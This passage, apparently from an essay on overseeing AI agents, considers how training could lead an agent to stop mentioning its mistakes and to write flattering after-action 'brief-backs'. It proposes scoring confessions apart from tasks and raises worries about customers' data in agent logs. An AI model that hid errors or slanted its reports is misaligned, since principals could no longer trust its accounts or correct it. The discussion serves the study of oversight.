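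Training might penalise the agent for admitting mistakes and so make it mention them less, as Google's accidental penalty did with shortcuts. An agent might also learn to write brief-backs that principals like to approve, much as Israeli pilots learned to fly in ways that would look good in the evening review. Developers could reduce these risks by turning a misunderstood order into a new training task and scoring the agent only on that task, not on what it said in the review. OpenAI scores confessions and tasks separately for a similar reason.

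A principal may not know whether a developer does this. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did not know what happened to the data they sent to the companies running their agents' models, and they worried especially about customers' data. The shop owner should find out before discussing 412 customers with an agent, and could remove their names from the log first.
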